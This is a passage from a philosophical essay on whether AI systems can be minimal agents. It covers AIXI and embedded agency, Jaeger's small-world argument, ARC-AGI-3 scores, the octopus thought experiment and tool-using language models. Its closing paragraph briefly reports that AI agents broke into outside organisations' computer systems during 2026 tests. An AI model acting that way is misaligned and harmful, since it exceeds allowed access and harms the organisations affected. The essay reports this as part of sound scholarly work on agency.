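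Alexei corresponds to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It rules out environments that don't fit its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a dualist, after Descartes, because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

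Demski and Garrabrant list four ways Emmy differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She can think about and change herself. She is also made of parts, which could work against one another.

Even choosing becomes hard to define. Alexei can treat the game as a function, work out what each button would lead to, and press the best one. But Emmy's decision is part of her world, and she will make only one. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To work out what to expect from taking the five, she would divide the probability of taking the five and getting a given result by the probability of taking the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined.

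A program that reasons by logical proof can do worse and actually take the five. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the five would pay more than taking the ten, and takes the ten if it can't find one. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0":

1. If the statement had a proof, the program would eventually find it and take the five.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true, since the program would get 5.
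3. The second half would be true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program didn't take the ten.
4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the program's logic can establish this.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself.
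6. So the proof exists, and given enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the five.

People don't reason like this, and Demski and Garrabrant present it as an open problem about how to define good decisions. It doesn't show that embedded agents can't act. Picking up a banknote is an ordinary choice, and a theory that can't describe Emmy making it is incomplete. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines one repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same method as everything else it observes, and reports both positive and negative results.

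The comparison also applies to a machine shut off from the world. Like Emmy, any actual computer is a physical object that the world can affect, and a spilt cup of coffee can change its policy for good. Something that acts on the world from outside and can't be touched by it is a mathematical idealisation.

The Breakout player is like Emmy in the room and like Alexei in the game. Its network sits in the same memory chips as the bricks and the ball, but no rule of the game lets the ball damage the network. Someone might require an agent to be part of the environment it acts on, perhaps because only then can the environment harm it. That would exclude the Breakout player and a brain in a vat whose simulated world can't injure it, but not everything in a sealed computer. A simulated cell is made of the same kinds of particles as its surroundings, and if enough links in its membrane disintegrate,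 its catalyst drifts away and the cell is gone.

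## The argument that algorithms are confined to a small world, 2019 to 2026

The biologist Johannes Jaeger would deny that either the Breakout player or the simulated cell is an agent, because he thinks every algorithm is confined to a world that people have specified for it. His paper *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* is the fullest recent statement of the claim that machines are cut off from the wider world. It combines a theory of organisms with a distinction that Leonard Savage drew for a quite different purpose.

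### An omelette and a map

Savage introduced small worlds in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to explain how a person should make decisions. In his best-known example, a man is finishing an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states of the egg and three acts, he has six outcomes to compare. He can work out the best act if he knows how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer. Savage's theory suits cases like this, where a person can list everything that matters beforehand, which he thought nobody could do even when planning a picnic.

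For Savage, a small world is a simplified description that somebody uses. The man lives in the large world, where the gas may run out or a neighbour may knock, but he ignores such possibilities while he thinks about the egg. Reasoning with a small world doesn't stop him from acting. Jaeger needs the stronger claim that an algorithm has only its small world.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith defended a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers do very well, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world. Suppose a car's navigation system shows a bridge that a flood has carried away. A sensible driver stops, because she cares about the river and the road, and uses the map only to find out about them. On Smith's view, someone with judgment knows the difference between a representation and the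 thing it represents, and judges the representation by whether it fits the thing. Following John Haugeland, he thought computers can't do this because they don't care about anything. Smith argued that none of the approaches known in 2019 was leading to judgment, though he didn't claim to have proved that no artificial system could ever have it.

A navigation system with a camera could notice the missing bridge and correct its map, and the Breakout player corrects its estimates too. Smith could reply that neither system cares whether it is right, in which case better sensors wouldn't help. His condition is also meant for judgment, which requires more than minimal agency. A bacterium has no map to compare with its pond, so the condition is of little use for understanding minimal agency.

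### The engine block and the coconut

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody can list in advance everything an object could be used for. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. None of these uses follows from another. Someone can know that the block is heavy enough to hold down papers without knowing that its corners are sharp.

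Psychologists call such opportunities affordances. According to Roli and colleagues, an algorithm can't discover new ones because it works from a fixed set of categories and can only deduce what they already imply. It can deduce how to open a coconut with an engine block if programmers tell it that engine blocks have hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable, but not without those facts.

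Roli and colleagues apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no reason to look for hardness, or to treat this discovery as more useful than finding that the block slides to the left. If opening the coconut takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot has no measure of improvement to guide it. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, unless somebody had programmed the answer.

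Some simulated players have used objects in ways nobody had programmed. In 2019, OpenAI described a simulated game of hide-and-seek between players trained by reinforcement learning. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and to lock the ramps in place so the seekers couldn't use them to climb in. The seekers then learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The designers hadn't known the simulation allowed this.

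Roli and colleagues reply that surprising behaviour of this kind may still follow from the program's rules. People may be surprised because they lack the time or memory to work it out. They make the same point about Avida, a program in which simulated organisms evolve. The organisms can start to feed on a new nutrient only because somebody made it a possible food when setting up the simulation.

But something similar may be true of engine blocks. If the laws of physics are fixed, a block can crack coconuts because of those laws and the arrangement of its atoms, even though nobody specified that use. Likewise, the designers of the hide-and-seek game wrote rules for how boxes move without listing what boxes are for. To keep the contrast between organisms and algorithms, Roli and colleagues have to hold that some of what organisms do goes beyond anything an algorithm could produce. They do hold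 this, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that people keep finding new uses for things, and the engine block example doesn't establish it.

Roli and colleagues also argue that an AI system has no agency because its inputs entirely determine its outputs, even if chance plays a part, whereas an organism's actions arise partly from its own history. In the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter replied that a language model has plenty of internal history, in what it learned during training and in the text it is processing. The Breakout player has a history too, since its response to a screen depends on thousands of earlier games. Roli and colleagues could reply that this is the wrong sort of history, because the player was never keeping itself in existence.

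### Jaeger's three steps

Jaeger's paper of 2024 puts that idea first. The argument has three steps:

1. Organisms produce themselves, so they have an intrinsic goal, which is to go on existing. An algorithm's goals come from people.
2. Computers keep software separate from hardware, while organisms have no such separation.
3. An algorithm therefore never gets beyond its own code, its data and the computing system it runs on. In Jaeger's words, its "model of the world is its world".

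The first step is close to what Hans Jonas said about need. To support the second, Jaeger describes how a cell makes its proteins. The cell's DNA encodes the enzymes that copy and read it. A new enzyme starts out as a chain, which folds into the right shape only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. So the part of a cell that resembles software helps make the hardware that reads it. A computer game doesn't make the chip it runs on, and it runs just as well when copied to another computer.

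This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously isolate the program from the world. Even if a program could run on another machine, it is still somewhere now. When Swift flew its drone, the network was a physical process in a particular chip, and it turned particular propellers.

The claim that an algorithm's model is its world has a more serious problem. Jaeger holds that nothing in a small world is hidden from the algorithm, but a poker program has no access to its opponent's cards, even if they are stored in the same computer. The Breakout player can wrongly predict where the ball will go. If its model were its world, its predictions could never fail, and a learning method that corrects failed predictions would have nothing to correct. The player is only part of the computer, so it can lack information about the cards or the ball that the computer as a whole contains.

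### The search for what is relevant

One of Jaeger's arguments concerns relevance. If the soup in a restaurant tastes wrong, the cause might be the salt, the stock, the pan, the tap water or the taster's cold, but it is unlikely to be the colour of the waiter's shoes. The cook can't check every fact about the restaurant, so he or she has to limit the search to facts that might matter.

An algorithm would have to pick out those facts by another search. That search would need limits too, and setting them would require information about which considerations were relevant. Finding that information would take a further search, and so on without end. Jaeger concludes that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined situations unless people first turn them into well-defined problems. He presents this as a general form of the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI about working out which facts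 matter in a given situation. Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of toy worlds is a related argument.

The regress does show that not every search can get its limits from an earlier search, but this is true of cooks as well as computers. An experienced cook doesn't consider the waiter's shoes and then reject them, because years of cooking have made some possibilities come to mind and not others. Jaeger explains bacteria similarly in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), saying that a bacterium goes for sugar and avoids toxins because it evolved to do so, without any philosophising. The regress ends in a mechanism that natural selection produced, since a bacterium has receptors for only some chemicals, and ancestors with less useful receptors left fewer descendants.

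Learning can also remove the need to search for reasons to ignore irrelevant details. After enough games, a neural network may respond strongly to the position of the ball and hardly at all to the border of the screen, because training has weakened its response to the border. The same happens in chess, which is a small world by any standard. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so AlphaZero, for example, uses a trained network to select which moves to examine. A program that gave every legal move equal attention would play badly, which counts against Jaeger's claim that the problem of relevance doesn't exist in a small world.

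A defender could answer that training helps only while new situations resemble old ones. Evolution has the same limitation. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for most of their history was the sea. On a beach beside a lit road, they crawl inland and often die.

Jaeger answers that people choose what the network learns to treat as relevant, so its sense of relevance serves their goals, whereas the bacterium's serves its own. This difference in goals may be important, but his argument began with it. The regress is unnecessary for someone who already accepts that an agent needs intrinsic goals, and it gives nobody else a reason to accept this, because evolution and learning both resolve it.

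### Who made the interface?

An obvious reply to Jaeger is to give the algorithm a body. Munger's *The Whirlpool of the Artificial* (2024) defines artificial intelligence as "intelligence within an artificial space". In a comment on the essay, Kenny Easwaran asked how this definition fits self-driving cars and robot dogs. Roads are artificial, with their stripes and signs, but people drive on them too. A robot dog on a search and rescue mission in a forest fire doesn't seem to be in an artificial space.

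Jaeger thinks the robot's body makes no difference. A camera turns light into numbers according to rules that engineers supplied, and other rules turn the program's numbers into leg movements. The program made neither the camera nor the motors, whereas an animal grows its own eyes and muscles. So even in the middle of a fire, the algorithm would remain in its small world, relying on an interface that somebody else provided.

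A cochlear implant is such an interface. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, a processor divides it by pitch, and electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve. Engineers designed the rules that turn sound into electrical pulses, and an audiologist adjusts them for each patient. The implant still lets a deaf woman hear sounds around her, so an interface does not cut its user off from the world just because other people made it. Similarly, a man who lifts a cup with a motorised artificial hand really lifts the cup, although a company made the motors and the software that controls the grip.

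In *The Cyborg Myth*, based on a talk from February 2026, Jaeger argues against the idea that engineers could replace every nerve cell in a brain with a device and leave the mind unchanged. He accepts that someone with an artificial leg is still the same person, and says nobody in their right mind would deny it. When the host of Brain Inspired raises the example of an artificial hand, Jaeger replies that bodies have a lot of spare capacity, and that replacing some parts is very different from replacing all of them.

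He could add that the woman with the implant still makes and repairs the rest of her body, including the nerve that the electrodes stimulate. That is a good reason to distinguish her from the robot dog, but it concerns what she is rather than how she is connected to the sounds around her. Sound reaches both of them through a microphone, rules that other people wrote, and electrical signals. If she is connected and the robot isn't, then "connected" just means that whatever receives the signals is alive.

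Another way to rescue the condition would be to require an agent to have made its own interface. The woman would then fail the condition for hearing. It would also separate two robot dogs with identical cameras and programs if one had assembled its own camera and the other had come complete from a factory. Who made a camera doesn't change what it lets through, so both dogs would see the same flames and avoid them in the same way. It would be strange to say that only one of them was in contact with the fire.

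Jaeger also considers a computer whose software controls the factory that makes its hardware. He objects that other machines must make the factory's machines, and others must make those, until people have to intervene. A cell avoids this regress because its processes make one another in a circle. A factory would avoid it too if its machines could together make every part of every machine in it. Nobody has built such a factory, and Jaeger may be right that nobody is close. But the regress alone doesn't show that one is impossible, since cells already form such circles. On Brain Inspired, Jaeger agreed that people might one day build a device with judgment, though he thought it would need a radically different design from present computers.

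### Is the line too sharp?

Jaeger accepts that a program could imitate self-production. Besides simulations like those of Varela and his successors, he mentions rewrite systems, which are programs that can change their own rules. He has two objections to treating such a program as equivalent to an organism. One is that it still depends on fixed rules from outside, such as the rules for how its instructions may change. But a living cell also depends on fixed rules from outside, just as Varela's simulated cell does.

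His other objection comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything a living system might do. Rosen's argument is controversial, and Jaeger explains that it allows for simulations of much of what a cell does. Even if Rosen is right, a simulated bacterium doesn't have to reproduce every possible future of a real one to act. It could steer towards simulated sugar even if it never evolved into anything new. If organisms can't be completely modelled, it doesn't follow that anything that can be completely modelled isn't an agent.

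Some biologists think the contrast between life and machines is too crude. Rouleau and Levin (2024), in *Discussions of machine versus living intelligence need more clarity*, complain that sharp distinctions haven't kept up with developmental biology or with hybrid robotics, which combines living and engineered parts. In 2020, Michael Levin and his colleagues introduced xenobots, tiny clumps of living frog cells in shapes that a computer program had designed. Xenobots can move through water and close up their wounds. People chose what the shapes were for, but the cells keep themselves alive, so whether a xenobot's goals come from inside or outside depends on the goal.

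Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, point out that ordinary bodies raise a similar puzzle. Cells cooperate to build an organism and adapt to unfamiliar circumstances, yet they do it through chemical and electrical events that biologists usually describe as machinery. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, published in Noema, Levin credits the machine picture with successes from vaccines to orthopaedic surgery, but he thinks biologists now also need methods that use living material's ability to learn and pursue goals.

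Jaeger can accept xenobots as agents, since he expects that if general intelligence is ever created, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Borderline cases don't rule out clear ones, so a laptop may still be as different from a frog as he believes. But the hybrids do make it harder to argue that something has no goals of its own merely because people designed it.

### Games without instructions

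Jaeger also makes a practical claim, that algorithms can't compete with people at ill-defined problems. A set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 comes fairly close to testing this. In the games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

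A hypothetical game might have a key that moves a blue block to the right, grey squares that stop it, and a level that ends when the block covers an outline of the same shape. The player would have to discover these rules by trying things, and guess that the outline mattered but a pattern along the edge did not. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

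The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player earns full credit for a level if it matches the human figure, up to 115 per cent if it uses fewer actions, and nothing if it doesn't finish. *Schema* (2026) adds that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player that needs twice as many as the human figure gets about a quarter of the credit.

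People can solve all the games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in an earlier preview, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, and the best AI system scored 12.58 per cent. The full set was much harder for AI. At its release, the best score among leading models was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

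Astra's two September scores differ because they come from different harnesses, not because Astra improved. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses its score, 62.7 per cent, to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context, the material a model has in front of it when it chooses its next move. In a long game, a player has to decide what to remember, which is partly a question of relevance, and some of the difference between the scores may come from help with that decision. People also play better with a notebook, and whether such an aid counts as part of the player depends on where one draws the boundary.

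Luck can't explain these scores. Before releasing the games, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the first. Roli and colleagues thought their coconut robot could succeed only by luck.

It is less clear how much of the rise since March came from getting better at ill-defined problems. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, although its preview version had scored only 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The text versions weren't exact equivalents, and the official scores come from different games, but the result suggests models had trouble with the shapes on the grid as well as with working out unstated goals. Practice on similar games may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier Gemini model used the colour code of older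 ARC puzzles without being told it, which suggests they were in its training data. To guard against this, the foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games out of general circulation.

Even with these doubts, the results count against the idea that an algorithm can work only on problems already defined for it. Each game has a definite winning state, but nobody describes it to the player. The player has to discover what the problem is before solving it, which is much of what Jaeger thought algorithms couldn't do.

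The games are nevertheless bounded in ways that a restaurant kitchen isn't. At any turn the player has at most 4,102 possible actions, including a click on each square. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers also made sure each game has a solution, which people can usually find within about twenty minutes. In *Between world models and model worlds*, Mitrokhov (2024) uses the term "model worlds" for environments that researchers build to train and test artificial agents, and notes that they also provide a curriculum. A kitchen doesn't present its easiest problems first, and fixing a bad soup may require something that isn't in the building.

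Savage was concerned with what the person making the decision can list. By that standard, such a game isn't a small world for a new player, who can't specify every rule as its designers could. Similarly, if people had always lived in a simulation, they would still have to work out why the soup tasted odd, even if a programmer outside had a complete specification of their world. An agent can therefore face ill-defined problems even in a world that somebody else has fully specified.

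Jaeger would call *E. coli* an agent, even though it would score zero on ARC-AGI-3, and would deny that Astra is one, because food matters to the bacterium and winning doesn't matter to Astra. On that view, Astra wouldn't be an agent even if it got a perfect score in an unbounded world, so its confinement to a small world can't be the basic reason for saying that it isn't one.

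## Language models, from text alone to live computer systems, 2020 to 2026

### The octopus and the pure thinker

A model that plays ARC-AGI-3 receives a new grid after every move. The language models of 2020 had nothing comparable. They had learned from text alone, and they returned a continuation of whatever passage they received. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a model can't learn what its words mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

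They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and telegraphing each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, posing as B.

Small talk goes well, because a friendly reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't connect "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it falls back on a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes somebody meant something by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks. She begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has no useful answer.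 When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it generated, "You're not going to get away with this!"

For Bender and Koller, meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. The messages in the cable contain only the expressions, so the octopus has no way to find what the speakers intend. The sensible advice that later models give about bears doesn't refute the argument, because many of those models learned from pictures and people's ratings as well as from text, and Bender and Koller could say that readers still supply the meaning.

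The story is less informative about agency, because the octopus is an agent from the start. It taps a cable, cuts it and impersonates B, all without understanding a word. So something can act even if the words it uses refer to nothing. But the octopus is an animal with a body, living in the sea, so the story doesn't show that a language model acts. At most, it gives a reason to doubt that a model can perform actions that require meaning what one says. If praising somebody is such an action, the octopus isn't praising A when it sends "great job", although it is certainly doing something.

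Some critics argue that language models can't think because they have no senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the assumption that thought requires senses, without claiming that language models think. He asks whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, a man created fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. This man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses that he isn't using.

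Chalmers's own example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. One such reason would be a discovery that all human thinking depends on the senses. Someone might then say that the system was not thinking but doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He answers that there is evidence that some human concepts, such as red, are tied to the senses, but much less evidence that others, such as two, are. He also thinks a being that met all the ordinary requirements for thinking would be thinking, however it worked inside.

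Chalmers doesn't draw a conclusion about agency, but proving a theorem involves trying an approach, seeing that it leads nowhere and choosing another. If that counts as doing something, a pure thinker would be an agent that had never had contact with any environment. It would refute even the version of Premise 1 that requires only past contact. This counterexample is weaker than the people in a simulation, because it rests on what people can conceive and not on how sure they are about themselves. It also assumes that the thinker guides its thoughts. If proofs merely ran through its mind, as a tune runs through somebody's head, it would have thoughts without doing anything.

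### Closing the loop

A language model has inputs and outputs, so it isn't a pure thinker. But Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, denies that the model alone is an agent in Norbert Wiener's cybernetic sense. A thermostat has a very simple model of the world, in which turning on the switch warms the room, and it also has a sensor and a switch. A language model has a far richer model of the world but no interface of its own. Usually a person provides one by typing in what has happened and acting on the reply.

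The bare model has a kind of loop, since it produces text piece by piece and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. But the loop returns only what the model itself wrote, so the model has nothing to discover. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

Kulveit and colleagues' paper applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to language models. According to the theory, living things keep reducing the gap between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their predictions or by changing the world. A woman who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise her expectation or put on a jumper. The paper argues that language models fit this pattern better than people think. Training reduces the gap by changing the model, and the model's outputs change the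 world, since people follow the plans it writes and other software runs on its text. But the paper found that models lacked a quick way to receive the effects of their outputs. An output might end up on a web page and become training data, but developers trained a new model only about once a year.

An earlier post on the same ideas, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, compares GPT to a listener in a second cave, who learns about the world by overhearing the people in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things. As more of what it overhears is about GPT or produced by it, GPT might start to recognise its own voice. Kulveit and colleagues give a simpler example of why acting helps. Someone watching dozens of security camera feeds can wave a hand to find out which person on the screens is them.

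On this account, passivity is a matter of degree, and a tighter loop would make a model more of an agent. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that an agent must have such a loop. When the loop runs through training, the effects of one model are registered by its successor, so if anything is an agent here, it is the whole series of models. The same is true when a line of bacteria evolves to avoid a poison.

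Tools close the loop without any new training. Suppose someone asks a tool-using model to find out why a program gives wrong averages:

1. The model outputs a command to read a file. Other software carries out the command and adds the file's text to the model's input.
2. The text shows that the program adds up the numbers and then divides by one more than it should. The model outputs a correction, and the file on the disk changes.
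3. The model outputs a command to run two tests. Given 2, 4 and 6, the program used to return 3, and it now returns 4, which is right. Given an empty list, it used to return 0, but it now tries to divide by zero and stops.
4. The error message becomes part of the model's input. The model outputs a second correction, so that the program reports "no data" when the list is empty, and runs the tests again. This time both succeed.

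In step 4 the model responds to a fault that its own correction in step 2 caused. This is a full sensorimotor loop, and it includes the readiness to correct that Harry Frankfurt thought essential to guiding a movement. The file and the text the model receives change during the loop, while the network stays the same.

The loop also weakens the comparison with the octopus. Bender and Koller allow that people can mean things about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems. A tool-using model can open the file it has named, change it, or find that it isn't there. They also describe a model trained on programs with no information about what any of them does when it runs. A tool-using model can run the program and receive the result. Its commands have a regular connection with the files they name, though this doesn't settle whether it means anything by "coconut".

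None of the four steps requires an internet connection. The model, the file and the tests could be inside one sealed computer, and the model would correct its mistake in the same way. So the loop is a reason to call the model an agent, but it does not support Premise 1. Miller thinks that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that an agent's level of agency is limited partly by how much it can affect. On that view, an internet connection would raise the model's level by letting it affect more.

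### Characters in the text

A model can continue a detective story, a love letter or an argument between two economists, writing each character differently. Some researchers infer that the agent, if there is one, is the character and not the model. Milička takes up this idea, which came from a pseudonymous blog post by Janus. On this view, the network is a substrate that, given the right starting text, simulates somebody, such as a helpful assistant. These simulations can contain others. In one experiment, Milička and colleagues had a model simulate an expert who was simulating a child who was imagining a friend's mind. Milička concludes that saying a model can't do something only ever means that nobody has yet found a character who can.

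Suppose a model is writing about a detective who searches a desk. If someone inserts the sentence "The drawer was locked", the detective looks for a key. Her behaviour therefore depends on her surroundings, unlike in a film, where changing the drawer would not change the next scene. But the model that writes her next move also writes whether she finds the key. If it writes that she finds the key under the lamp, then that is where the key was, as in the children's games that J. David Velleman contrasted with virtual worlds. A character in such a story has something like an environment, but one that cannot surprise the model writing her.

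This changes when something other than the model determines part of what happens. A person might write the other characters' lines, or a game program might keep track of where the key is. The model could also be simulating an assistant with access to a real computer, so that when the assistant says it will delete a file, a real file disappears. Similarly, an actor playing a waiter at a dinner theater really carries soup to the audience, even though the waiter is fictional.

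It is harder to say whether the agent is the assistant or the network. The actor carrying the soup has a life and aims apart from the role. If the network has no aims apart from those of the characters it produces, only the assistant's goals can explain why the file was deleted. One could then call the network running the assistant the agent, much as one calls a person an agent without choosing between the person and the person's character. On either answer, the deletion is something the system did.

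### ChatGPT and three conditions

Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 definition of minimal agency, has since applied it to language models. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that ChatGPT fails two of the definition's three conditions and only partly meets the third.

ChatGPT fails the condition of individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say whether the condition should apply to the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the chips underneath, which work the same way whatever they are processing. ChatGPT also fails the condition of normativity, because people defined the errors that its training reduced, and it isn't at risk of falling apart if it gets something wrong. As evidence, they point out that a model can often identify a mistake in its own answer when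 asked, but otherwise continues as if it hadn't made one.

The condition of interactional asymmetry requires a system to be a source of its interaction with its surroundings. By default, ChatGPT waits for a prompt, responds and stops. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. Memory files, plans and tools serve a language model in the same way, so Barandiaran and Almendros grant that adding them moves it closer to meeting the condition.

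They use these results to distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a sequence of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end state. An action gets its purpose from the agent that performs it. They use the neutral word "task" for a job that either a machine or a person can do. Adding up a restaurant bill is a task, which is an operation when a till does it and an action when a waiter does. ChatGPT's answers have the structure of purposeful talk because it learned from people who were talking for a purpose. They hold that the purpose belonged to those people, not to ChatGPT.

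This vocabulary is useful, but it doesn't help decide whether a system is an agent. To know whether the model's correction to the averages program was an operation or an action, one must already know whether the model is an agent, and that depends entirely on the three conditions.

Some of the evidence about those conditions is now out of date. In the example of the averages program, the model corrects its mistake after a test fails, without anyone asking it to. Such correction matters most in long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that without a person in the loop, small errors can ruin the whole job, and they imagine a cake mixture with eggshells in it that ends up in the fridge. If a system gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects anything, its chance of completing fifty steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If it catches and repairs nine errors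 out of ten, the chance that no errors remain rises to about 90 per cent.

Their claim that a model isn't directly affected by its own activity is true of the network while people are using it. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so the finished network is partly a result of what earlier versions did. Animals form habits in a similar way, and Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits could make something an agent without metabolism.

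But an animal's habits weaken if it stops exercising them, while a trained network stored on a disk stays the same for as long as the disk lasts. Better tools and longer tasks haven't changed that, and they haven't let the system decide for itself what counts as a mistake. In the example, somebody else wrote the tests. ChatGPT failed these two conditions outright in 2024, and later systems have made the least progress on them.

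### A definition by function, or by other people

Functionalists think these are the wrong conditions. They hold that a state of a system is a belief or a goal because of how inputs cause it and how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros set out this case before rejecting it. A man reads that it will rain, believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. A language model can make the same inference. It can't see the rain, but the man only read about it too. It has no hands, but it can send a message telling someone else to take an umbrella.

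They object that an output isn't automatically an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not, even if the movements are alike. They are right, but a functionalist can explain the difference. If somebody moved the bicycle, the person reaching for it would change direction, and the wind would not. By this test, the tool-using model is more like the person, because a different error message would have led to a different correction.

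John Searle would reply that following rules for symbols never amounts to having a goal or a belief. Barandiaran and Almendros share some of his doubts, but they give a reason for caution about his Chinese room thought experiment. They estimate that a person working 40-hour weeks would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic GPT-3 performs to summarise a short essay. People may have poor intuitions about a process on that scale. This makes the thought experiment weaker evidence about language models than it was about the small programs of 1980, though it doesn't show that Searle is wrong.

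The philosopher Alva Noë rejects even the functionalists' starting point in *Rage against the machine*, where he holds that computers "don't actually do anything" and don't even compute. If he is right, a computer doesn't add any more than a simulated storm makes anyone wet, and comparing agency to addition gives no reason to think that a program could act. On this view, people do the computing and use the machine for it, as they use an abacus. This fits a pocket calculator fairly well but the averages program less well, because nobody chose the second correction or even saw the error that prompted it.

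In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle objected to the premise, shared by functionalists and most of their opponents, that agency is a property of an individual. They drew on work in anthropology that describes agency by two features, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. It depends on other people, so an agent can't have it alone. Of six definitions from the 1990s that they examined, including Franklin and Graesser's, only one included any element of accountability.

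Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations. They compare a person walking, a person driving and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car, where it becomes unclear who should answer for an accident. They also suspect that talk of increasingly agentic AI is motivated by a wish to avoid blame, since the company that made a model may escape it if people accept that the model acted.

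That is a good reason to be careful about responsibility, but it is less convincing as an account of minimal agency. The woman on the island who grabs sticks to fight off a bear is doing something, although nobody is there to hold her to account. Bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone existed to attribute agency to them. Timaite and Castelle describe another kind of connection that an agent might need, which is membership of a society whose members answer to each other, and a machine's power supply and sensors have no bearing on that.

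Some actions may still not come from the model alone. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose software keeps suggesting the next phrase, in a style learned from the writer's earlier documents. The writer accepts some suggestions and adapts to others, and may end up unable to say who chose a given sentence. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly in the person and partly in the software. Asking only whether the software wrote the sentence by itself would be misleading.

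### Anything to lose?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, so such AI systems are not causally isolated from the wider world. People who still deny that they are agents need a different reason, and they usually argue that the systems have no intrinsic goals and nothing at stake.

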